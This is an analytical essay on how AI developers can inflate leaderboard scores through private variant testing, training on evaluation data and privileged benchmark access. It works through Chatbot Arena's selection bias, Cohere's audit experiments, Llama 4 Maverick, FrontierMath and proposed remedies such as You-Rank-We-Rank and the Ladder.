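Suppose a developer tests two identical variants of a model in private and publishes only the higher score. By chance, each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Both scores are too low one time in four, and at least one is too high the other three times. The published score is therefore 5 points too high on average, whereas the score from a single test would be right on average.

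The same reasoning works for any number of equally good variants. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant scores x or less. The highest of N scores is x or less only if all N scores are, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, provided the errors are independent. The average advantage of the highest score over a single score is then the area between the two curves:

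expected gain = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx.

A number between 0 and 1 shrinks when multiplied by itself, so the area is positive whenever N is at least two and the scores vary. Singh and colleagues prove this in an appendix to their audit. The result holds whatever the shape of the errors, and a developer that honestly picks its best-scoring variant gets the same upward bias as one that submits copies in the hope of a lucky result.

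The bias depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error and about half the usual 95% margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected bias is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on N. That number is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table gives the bias in Arena points for equally good variants.

| Variants tested | Standard error of 10 points | Standard error of 5 points |
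|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 20 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

After 1,000 votes, the present minimum for a private test, a model's score has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before Llama 4. A developer that tested that many equally good variants, with 1,000 votes each, could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. That variant would appear equal to a model that was really 20 points better, from a rival that had submitted only one.

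The first few variants add most of the bias. Going from one variant to three adds 8 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 2. The auditors' proposed cap of three variants would remove a little over half of the bias for a developer testing 27. Longer tests would also reduce the bias, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

### What new votes remove

Once the developer has chosen a variant, new votes are no more likely to overrate it than they are any other model. A score that Arena calculates from those votes alone has no selection bias, even if the developer tested a hundred variants first. If Arena pools the new votes with the private ones, the bias shrinks gradually as new votes come in. If 1,000 private votes produced a bias of 20 points, it would take 19,000 new votes to reduce it to one point.

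The bias is therefore largest when a model first appears on the leaderboard, which is also when people are most interested in it. LMArena disclosed in its reply to the audit that it used to announce a privately tested model's score after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Under that rule, a model's first public score could be based largely on the votes that had led the developer to choose it. Arena's current "preliminary" label warns readers about the bias but does not remove it.

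Real differences between variants remain after new votes come in. Suppose the true strengths of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The best score will then be about 28 points above the family's average. Half of that lead is luck, so the released model will settle about 14 points above the average. If the standard deviation of true strengths is 20 points instead, the best score will be about 45 points above the average, and 36 of those points will last.

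When the variants differ more, the developer gains more in total, and less of that gain comes from luck. LMArena's assurance that selection bias disappears with new votes applies only to the part that comes from luck.

Arena accounts for only part of the lasting gain, however. A developer without private testing on Arena would still compare its candidates on its own tests, and would often choose a better-than-average one. Few companies choose a model for release at random, although Singh and colleagues contrast "informed selection" on Arena with "unguided selection". Private testing adds only the difference between the variant that Arena's voters prefer and the one the developer would have chosen anyway.

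### The critics' simulations

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200. They generated artificial battles for up to 50 variants, calculated the scores with the Bradley–Terry model and recorded the highest. The results reported in the May 2025 text of the paper are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in a box summarising the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

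The two figures cannot describe the same simulation, because the expected top score always rises with the number of variants. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so 20 variants would gain about 120. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27, so ten would gain about 40.

Even the smaller of these is well above the random error of about 10 points in a score after 1,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain must then come from real differences built into the family. With a standard error of 10 points, luck would account for only about 7 of the 50 points, and the other 43 would remain after any number of new votes. LMArena objected that the variance was arbitrary and that the result has no bearing on Arena itself. The objection is sound about the size of the gain, because the simulation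 shows what would happen if variants differed by an assumed amount. Finding out how much they do differ required real variants.

In a second simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose the best of several variants while the other developer submitted only one. This can happen when the two families overlap in quality, and the resulting ranking may be correct, since the best member of a weaker family may be better than a typical member of a stronger one. The ranking is wrong only to the extent that the winner's score was due to luck. Even when the ranking is right, a developer that didn't know it could test several variants has lost an opportunity.

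### Two live tests

The auditors also tried the strategy on Arena itself, limiting each test to two models to avoid using too many volunteers' votes. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart, at 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If the errors were independent, the margin for the difference was about 30 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four.

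LMArena, which gives the scores as 1054 and 1069, argued that the overlapping margins show no real difference in performance. That is true, but it does not answer the critics' objection that a developer could publish only the higher score. The critics already knew that the models were identical. The 17-point gap does overstate what the developer should expect to gain, since taking the better of two such scores instead of a single one adds about 6 points on average.

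For the other test, the auditors submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been among the final candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some of Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error are wider than in the first test, up to 29 points for the higher score and 23 for the lower, and the two ranges overlap slightly. The margin of error for the difference between the scores is about 34 points, so the 38-point gap is probably not due to chance alone.

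The paper describes the two figures as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models". If the authors picked them from several readings taken over time, the gap is a product of that selection, and chance could explain more of it.

Taken at face value, the result suggests that two serious candidates from the same company can differ by more than luck. It also fits the smaller of the two simulated figures. If variants' scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, two variants would differ by about 30 on average. But one pair of models from one company cannot establish how much Meta's 27 variants or Google's ten varied. Some variants may differ only in a late stage of training, while others may differ in size.

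### Arena's 11 points

The formula above supports LMArena's estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, if the 3,000 votes are per variant. A standard error of 10 points after 1,000 votes falls to about 6 after 3,000, so the expected gain from 50 variants would be about 13 points. Ties count as half a win, which reduces the random error a little further.

But few developers could run such a test. Testing fifty variants with 3,000 votes each would take 150,000 votes, more than five weeks of the site's entire traffic at the average rate of its first two years. Shorter tests are more practical and leave more room for luck. LMArena's estimate also leaves out real differences between variants.

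*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, reports a similar figure based on real votes. Messing drew repeated random samples from 4,676 Arena battles to measure how much each model's score varied by chance. With a median of only 163 votes per model, the expected gain from 27 variants was 45 points. Messing projected a gain of about 10 points for models with 3,464 votes, the median at launch on the live leaderboard. Under the square-root rule, having about 21 times as many votes divides the gain by about 4.6.

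The projection assumes that the variants are equally good, that their errors are independent and that the developer always publishes the highest-scoring one. It also assumes that each variant receives 3,464 votes, the number a typical model has when it joins the public leaderboard. Private variants may have had far fewer when their developer chose between them. With 2,000 votes each, the projected gain is 13 points, and with 1,000 it is 18.

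The estimates therefore agree more closely than the dispute suggests. When a developer tests 27 equally good variants, luck adds about 10 points to the highest score after a long test and about 20 after a short one. The critics' much larger estimates also include real differences between variants, which neither LMArena nor Messing tried to measure.

More votes are a remedy only when people do the voting. Many other leaderboards save money by having a language model compare the answers. Messing found that with a single AI judge and one set of instructions, a developer testing 27 variants would still gain 41 points at 3,464 votes per model, because the judge's quirks do not average out over more battles. Averaging over three judges and five versions of the instructions cut the gain to 7 points, slightly less than with human voters. Messing discloses having accepted a job at Google DeepMind,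 whose models Arena ranks, but anyone can check the 10-point projection from the published figures.

### When variants share their luck

The calculations so far assume that the error in each variant's score is independent. On a test with fixed questions, related models share much of this error, because they answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit one variant, those questions probably suit the others too. Twenty-seven identical models on such a test would all get the same score, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing the highest.

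Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how much similarity between variants reduces the problem. They measured similarity by the correlation between the variants' random errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. They then calculated how large a lead over a rival must be to count as evidence, at the usual 5% significance level, that the developer has a better model. A developer with one variant needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors. With 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56, it needs a lead of 2.68 standard errors, the same as with 14 independent variants.

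Across the correlations they considered, 27 related variants count as anything from about 5 independent ones to about 19:

| Correlation between variants' errors | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

An outsider cannot tell which row applies, because the correlation between private variants is unknown. Yang and Chen found it hard to measure even for models they had trained themselves. For five versions of one small model, they found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 when they gave the two tests equal weight, as a leaderboard would. Under equal weighting, the smaller test contributed 91% of the random variation in the combined score because it had only 1,319 questions, against 14,042 in the larger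 one, and the models' errors were much less alike on the smaller test. When they treated whole subjects in the larger test, instead of single questions, as the unit of random sampling, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of open models that used six sets of fixed questions. They compared each of 394 models with the next-highest-scoring model from a different developer. In 391 cases the lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the usual threshold for significance.

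For that leaderboard, hidden testing was a minor problem compared with chance. Even if no one had tested privately, readers could not have relied on differences between neighbouring ranks, though models ranked further apart may well differ.

Hidden testing could still matter for the three leads that passed. Assuming a correlation of 0.56, the top model's lead would pass if its developer had tried five variants but fail if it had tried 20. Yang and Chen do not claim that the developer tried either number. They took the figure of 27 from Meta's tests on Arena, and use it to show how much a claim depends on the number of variants tried, which readers don't know.

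Similarity between variants does much less to limit the gain from luck on Arena itself. Fresh prompts make Arena harder to memorise than a fixed test, but each variant meets different users with different prompts, so even identical models can score differently by chance, as Cohere's two copies did. Yang and Chen analysed 135,632 public Arena battles and found that the errors of models from the same developer were almost uncorrelated. They caution that this is partly due to how the site assigns battles, and they looked at only five pairs of models. Still, 27 similar variants on Arena probably give a developer nearly as many chances of a lucky score as 27 independent ones would.

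The top model in those battles led by 2.47 standard errors, which was convincing if its developer had tested one variant but not if the developer had tested 27. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, was convincing in either case. A leaderboard can therefore still be useful after a correction for hidden testing, but a lead must be larger to be convincing.

The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before it saw any results. If a developer instead tests a few variants, studies their scores and then builds new ones, the number of variants no longer measures how much it has adapted to the test. Yang and Chen therefore recommend that leaderboards publish how many variants each developer had, with a record of how and when it chose them.

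### Asking developers to rank their own models

A developer can get several chances without private testing by releasing near-copies of a model on the public leaderboard, where the luckiest will rank highest. New votes do not solve this as easily as they do with private testing, because every copy keeps receiving votes and the developer benefits from whichever is ahead at the time.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that developers benefit from submitting near-copies of a model under Arena's current ranking method. Their theorem applies to a model that has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard its developer cares about. If there are enough models and votes, one more copy raises the developer's expected reward. Competition from the copy also changes the other models' scores slightly, but this effect shrinks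 as votes accumulate and does not cancel the benefit. In the simplest case, ten developers each have one equally good model and a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits ten copies instead of one, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

Small differences in score matter because the top models' scores are close together. Hays and colleagues note that Arena's top model would beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. Neighboring models in the top 20 are therefore about 3 points apart on average, so 10 to 20 points of luck could move a model up three to seven places.

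One simulation estimated the gain from copies by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generating new votes. One extra copy moved some models up about eight places on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. The gain was much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes. The best models also gained little, because a model already near first place has little room to rise.

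A proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, would require each developer to rank its own models. Arena would calculate scores from the votes as it does now, then lower scores where necessary so that no model scored higher than one its developer had ranked above it.

Suppose Cohere has to rank its two identical copies before the votes come in, and it puts copy A first. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, B's published score drops to 1052. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, both scores stand. Either way, Cohere's best published score is A's. The second copy doesn't give Cohere another chance at a high score, because Cohere has to rank the copies before it knows which one will be luckier.

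Hays and colleagues proved that this works for any number of copies and any rankings the developers submit. With enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The guarantee is approximate because an extra copy still changes the competition slightly. In their simulations, copies brought no gain on average, although a few models still moved up by about two places. Arena would not need to detect copies, which would be difficult when companies keep their models secret.

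The method can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers know things about their models that the votes do not yet show. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. In simulations, the method was more accurate than Arena's current one even when developers made a fair number of mistakes, but less accurate when they made many. A variant addresses this by using a developer's ranking only where the margins of error overlap, so clear evidence from the votes takes priority.

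A developer might also have reasons to rank its own models falsely. Suppose its strongest model is proprietary and has no chance of ranking first overall, while its second-best is open-weight and could lead the ranking of open models. If the developer ranked them honestly, an unluckily low score for the proprietary model could also lower the open model's score, so the developer might put the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that Arena could remove this incentive by applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, though the order of two models might then vary between leaderboards.

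A developer could still submit copies one after another and rank each new copy above the earlier ones until one of them did well. Arena would have to limit such changes to the developer's ranking, but the paper does not specify how.

You-Rank-We-Rank removes the luck from public copies, but it would not by itself have prevented what Meta did, because it doesn't cover variants that a developer tests privately and then withdraws. For those, Hays and colleagues rely on fresh votes, which remove the luck from private selection. They point out that private tests could even help developers rank their models correctly, as long as Arena left the private votes out of the public scores.

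### What the private test logs would settle

All these estimates depend on information available to Arena but not to outsiders. Singh and colleagues could count other companies' private variants but could not see their scores. They therefore could not tell whether Meta or Google released its highest-scoring variant, an assumption on which the best-of-N calculation is based. A developer that gave more weight to cost, speed or its own tests would gain less from luck than the formula predicts.

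Arena could measure the luck by comparing the last private score of each model released after private testing with a score based only on votes since the release. The differences would average about zero if selection had no effect, but if developers were choosing lucky variants, scores would fall after release, and they would fall furthest for developers that had tested the most variants. A single comparison would be too noisy to mean much, but the average over 50 releases would be accurate to about three points, enough to tell a typical bias of 5 points from one of 20. Arena would have to leave out cases like Llama 4, in which the tested and released models were different.

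Researchers could also use the logs to estimate how much variants really differ, which the critics had to assume in their simulation. Random error adds a known amount of variation to the scores. If the scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 14 points and a standard error of 10, their true strengths would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the standard deviation of the scores were no larger than the standard error, there would be no evidence that the variants differed in strength, and new votes would eventually erase the whole advantage.

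The test dates also help show how the developer used the results. Twenty-seven variants that all began testing in the same week look like a fixed set from which the developer picked one. A series of small batches, each better than the last, would suggest that the developer used each batch's results to build the next. Formulas for best-of-N selection would then miss much of the gain, because they don't account for what the developer learned from the tests.

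To run all these checks, outsiders would need only the number of variants behind each release, each variant's votes and score, and the dates.

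## Whether evaluation data brings overfitting or real improvement

Besides choosing between finished variants, a developer can train its next model on what it learned from testing the last one. Singh and colleagues concluded in their audit that access to Arena's data leads to overfitting, relying mainly on one experiment with a small language model.

### Training a model on Arena's conversations

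Singh and colleagues made three fine-tuned versions of a base model with 7 billion parameters, the one used for Cohere's Command family, and varied only the mix of training examples. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training, here on example prompts with answers. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples in the three runs. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

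The three models then answered the 500 English prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team built from difficult prompts on the site. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena data in the mix | Arena examples (approximate) | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
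|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 50,000 | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 116,000 | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's abstract reports a relative gain of up to 112%, based on a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. In Arena scores, that rise would take a model from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

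Most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples, which added 19 points, while the next 67,000 added only 7. Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because some large developers may have five to ten times as much data, but these diminishing returns suggest that the extra data would help much less than that ratio implies. Small developers could also get part of the benefit without privileged access, because one public Arena release contains 106,000 battles with their conversations, twice as many examples as the 30% mix needed.

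### Why the result fits both explanations

Singh and colleagues argue that the gains are specific to Arena, because the ArenaHard score rose while the MMLU score did not. This follows only if a general improvement would also raise the MMLU score, which there is little reason to expect. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so it does not test whether a model can explain something clearly, follow a user's instructions or write a working program. A short round of fine-tuning also changes how a model answers much more than it changes what it knows, so a model that had become much better at conversation would probably get about the same MMLU score.

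The MMLU scores also fit overfitting poorly. The model with 30% Arena data lost 2.1 points, while the one with 70% lost only 0.6. If Arena data had reduced general ability, the larger share should have reduced it more. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference of more than about one point is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But the auditors trained only one model on each mixture, and a second run might have given a different result. In an appendix, they describe the three scores as "very similar". In slides for a later presentation, Singh, Nan and colleagues put this finding under the heading "overfitting risk", which is closer to what the experiment supports.

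LMArena objected to the use of ArenaHard as the test, because ArenaHard is fixed and has no human votes, so a gain on it is not a gain on Arena. The auditors chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that figure comes from comparing models that differ widely in ability, and the two tests might rank three versions of one small model differently. ArenaHard's AI judge could also give higher scores for habits that human voters would ignore. Still, Arena's own team published ArenaHard as a cheap substitute for human votes, so LMArena is in a weak position to dismiss it altogether.

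A larger uncertainty is which models wrote the Arena answers that Singh and colleagues trained their own model to imitate. They describe this part of the mix as samples from Arena battles but do not name the models. The battle records available to them contained both competitors' answers, and many competitors were far stronger than their 7-billion-parameter model. If the mix included these stronger models' answers, training on them would probably have improved the small model on almost any test of conversation.

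If rivals' answers produced most of the gain, the experiment would be weak evidence for the value of the prompts. The critics' argument about access would also be weaker, because test traffic does not include those answers. If Cohere's own models wrote the answers, the prompts account for more of the gain.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would vary only the prompts. A developer could take 50,000 prompts from Arena and 50,000 from users of a different chatbot, and have the same strong model answer all of them. It would then fine-tune one copy of its own model on each set. Any consistent difference between the two copies would come from the prompts.

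The developer would compare the copies in new Arena battles and in blind comparisons by people who do not use Arena, such as nurses or lawyers with tasks from their own work. The table shows what to expect of the copy trained on Arena's prompts.

| Explanation | New Arena battles | Outsiders' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Wins more than half | Wins half or fewer |
| Real improvement | Wins more than half | Wins more than half |
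| Arena's prompts have no special value | Wins about half | Wins about half |

If one copy's true win rate is 55%, the experiment would need about 800 votes to detect the difference four times out of five. Arena collected that many about every five hours, on average, in its first two years.

Another design leaves part of a test out of the training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports training a small GPT-2 model on nine of the ten tests in HELM Lite, a public suite, and trying it on the tenth. It found that a model can get strong leaderboard scores by seeing selected tests in advance, without any meaningful ability to generalise. An equivalent check for Arena would be to train a model on every kind of prompt except coding, then see whether voters also preferred its code.

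Researchers could also measure how much of the 26-point gain came from style. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores on the second version of ArenaHard both with and without an adjustment for style. If most of the gain disappeared after such an adjustment, it would mean Cohere's model had mainly learned how voters like an answer to look.

### How well old prompts predict new ones

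New prompts protect Arena from overfitting only to the extent that they differ from earlier ones. The audit examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that 7.3% of the December prompts recurred word for word in January. The share rose to 9% when Singh and colleagues also counted prompts that a language model identified as having nearly the same meaning.

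These figures probably understate how often prompts recur, because Cohere saw only the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models. If somebody repeated a December prompt in January and Arena sent it to two other companies' models, Cohere had no record of the repeat. A developer with a larger share of the traffic would find more matches. But some repeats are of little use to any developer, such as common greetings and the favourite questions that many users probably paste into several battles in a row.

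Memorising repeated prompts would bring only a small gain. Suppose a model won 70% of its battles on the 9% of prompts that recur, and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate would be 51.8%, which would raise its score by about 13 Arena points. The same reasoning applies to the ArenaHard result. If 9% of the test prompts had close matches in the training data, and the model won on all of them, memorisation would account for at most 7 of the 26 points.

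Knowing what kinds of questions people ask is more useful. Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. A developer that noticed this could really improve its model by training it on more Russian text. It could also train the model on puzzles that Arena's users like, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which would win votes but make the model little better at anything else. The data hardly covers some abilities. At the time of the audit, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, so a developer could not learn from them how its model handles a long contract.

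At least one large developer has trained on prompts of this kind. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites Google's Gemma models as an example of fine-tuning on LMSYS conversations to raise an Arena score. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 confirms that the company trained on the prompts, but not the answers, from a public collection of a million such conversations. The claim that Google did this to raise its score is Bansal and Maini's interpretation. Any other developer could have downloaded the same data. The example makes it more plausible that companies also train on the newer prompts they receive privately, but does not prove it.

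### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the clearest case of a developer tuning a model for Arena's voters. An experimental version of Maverick took second place with an Arena score of 1417. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it entered in 32nd place. Patel later gave its rank as 35th.

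The published battles included many long, chatty answers full of emoji, and Arena found in an early analysis that style and tone mattered to the model's success. The two versions came from the same family, so differences in knowledge probably don't explain the 30-place gap. Since the gap is also too large to be luck, most of it must come from how Meta tuned the model.

The experimental version may not have been worse for other purposes. Arena's users preferred it to most other models without knowing its name, and some people outside Arena might have preferred it too. Outsiders could not test it because Meta kept it private. The best evidence of overfitting is therefore Zuckerberg's admission that such tuning had led Meta astray.

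It is also unclear which evaluation data Meta used. It might have trained on Arena's prompts, but it could have produced a similar model from public preference data and used private scores to choose the most popular variant. Arena's later rule on identical versions still allows a company to tune a model for Arena's voters, provided it releases the same model to everyone.

### A secret test whose sponsor had the answers

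Tests with secret questions are meant to prevent developers from preparing in this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such tests in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years, and that researchers have found questions from widely used test suites in training data. Their proposals include test sets under strict access controls, but these controls do not help if a competing developer has access.

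FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

In January 2025, Epoch added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. OpenAI's contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians.

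OpenAI could have gained an advantage even if it kept that promise. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can use the results to choose between training methods, and can study its model's mistakes in detail. OpenAI's rivals had to rely on Epoch to test their models, or on the few sample problems Epoch had published.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's earlier result. Epoch suggested that the gap might have come from OpenAI allowing more computing time for each problem, or from its own use of a newer set of problems, rather than from inflation of the earlier score. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, so, as with Llama 4, the public had seen a score for a model it could not use.

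Epoch has since withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, which allows the kind of comparison that the ArenaHard experiment lacked. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions its developer has than on the others, it has probably overfitted. The comparison would reveal wholesale memorisation, but with only 50 withheld problems it could miss an advantage of five or ten percentage points. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 points between the 50 problems and the other 250.

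### Evaluators who also sell training data

Scale AI sells developers training data made by human experts and runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models using private questions and expert judges. Bansal and Maini point out that its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranked. A company in this position has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients. It may also favour them by accident, if the same people write the training data and judge the models.

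Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental kind of bias with two imaginary firms, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o played Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's, because the two models had almost the same Arena score at the time. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's, then gave both copies 805 new queries. Each firm's experts judged both copies' answers. Neither firm gave its client any information about the test.

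| Judge | Preferred Alpha's client | Preferred Beta's client | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 to 996 |
| Beta (Claude) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 to 1040 |

Each firm ranked its own client first. Beta's client was probably the better model, since it won 55% of all verdicts, but Alpha's experts ranked it slightly behind. Switching judges moved each model's score by 44 points, more than the gain from choosing the luckiest of 27 variants.

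Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. The figures do not support this, because both come from the same difference of 93 verdicts, which they divided by 721 for GPT-4o and by 885 for Claude. The simulation shows that the judges disagree in the expected direction, but it cannot show that one is more biased than the other.

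The effect may be weaker in people. Bansal and Maini cite earlier research in which language models recognised and favoured their own writing, and a firm's human experts presumably differ from one another more than one model's repeated answers do. The two researchers also say they did not see this effect in SEAL's rankings at the time. Maini was working for DatologyAI, another company that prepares training data.

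The simulation also casts some doubt on the ArenaHard result, because GPT-4o also judged that experiment. If the Arena data included many answers from OpenAI's models, GPT-4o may have favoured the model that learned from them. In the simulation, Alpha's client won about 12 percentage points more often with GPT-4o as judge than with Claude. A preference of that size could explain part, but not all, of the 26-point gain.

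Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers and separate the staff who supply training data from those who run tests, much as banks separate departments with conflicting interests. Scale AI's ties to Meta have since become much closer. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work.

### What repeated scores reveal

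A developer that gets enough scores on a hidden test can learn about the test without seeing any of its questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions in which contestants upload predictions and receive a score.

A contestant who guesses at random on a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions will get about 50% correct, typically 1.3 percentage points above or below that. If the contestant submits 100 sheets of random guesses and reverses every answer on those that score below 50%, the sheets will then be 51.3% correct on average. Taking the majority answer to each question partly cancels out the errors, so the combined sheet is about 60% correct. With 1,000 sheets it would be about 79% correct. The contestant still knows nothing about the subject and would score about 50% on a new set of questions.

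For k sheets and n questions, the expected score is approximately

Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The leak therefore depends on the number of scores relative to the size of the test, and small tests leak fastest.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so a slightly lucky submission looks the same as an unlucky one. They proved that the error in the leading score then stays within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, even thousands of extra submissions add little to this error.

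AI developers usually submit a model instead of a sheet of answers, so they cannot reverse wrong answers in this way. But a developer that repeatedly adjusts its model and keeps whichever version scores best on the same hidden questions exploits the same leak more slowly.

The ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, has acknowledged this problem. Its 2024 technical report said that four competitions since 2020 had used the same 100 private puzzles, and that contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them. The organisers warned that the scores could have leaked information about the puzzles. For the next version, in 2025, they made two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Contestants see their scores on one set during the competition, and scores on the other decide the final result. The organisers also use a "semi-private" set to test commercial models, because when a model runs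 on its developer's servers, the developer receives every puzzle it attempts. Developers receive Arena's prompts in the same way.

Arena's fresh prompts protect it better against this leak, but its voters' preferences change more slowly than its prompts do. A developer learns a little more about those preferences from each private score and can use what it learns in the next round of battles.

### How many test sets a developer needs

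*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) estimates how much access to test questions could help a developer on leaderboards that combine many tests. For each model on a leaderboard, the paper calculates how many of the tests its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. It treats the tests as voters in an election and the developer as someone who bribes them. It assumes that training on a test moves the developer's model to the top of that test's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order.

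They applied the method to MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tests that the median model would need.

| How the leaderboard combines tests | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Average share of rival models beaten | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

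Average scores are easier to manipulate than rankings based on how many rivals a model beats, because a very high score on one test can make up for weak scores elsewhere. If training raises a model from 60% to 100% on one MMLU subject, its average over 57 subjects rises by 0.7 points, and the same gain on 16 subjects adds 11 points. The ranking doesn't depend on the size of each win, so a model that already beat most of its rivals on a subject gains little from a perfect score.

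A developer with access to only one or two of these tests could not make a typical model look like the best. The advantage is greater near the top, where a model may be so close to the leader that a single test could put it ahead. The developers with the most access to evaluation data also tend to have models near the top, so a small leak would matter most for them.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on can be computationally intractable when the ranking is based on the number of rivals beaten. This offers limited protection in practice, because a developer that can afford to train on every test it has does not need to find the cheapest set.

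The calculation assumes pure overfitting, in which training on one test puts the model at the top of that test and leaves its other scores unchanged. If training on one subject also helped with others, a developer would need fewer tests, but part of its rise would be a real improvement.

Most Arena prompts never recur, so they help developers less directly. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish training on a test's own questions from "training on the test task", in which a developer uses its knowledge of the test to choose other training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who introduced that term, proposed fine-tuning every model on the same relevant data before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from extra training on the task. On Arena, this would show how much of a large developer's lead remained after its rivals had trained on the same prompts. Outsiders could do this with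 open-weight models, but for most proprietary models they would need the developers' help.

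## Whether the advantage compounds into industry concentration

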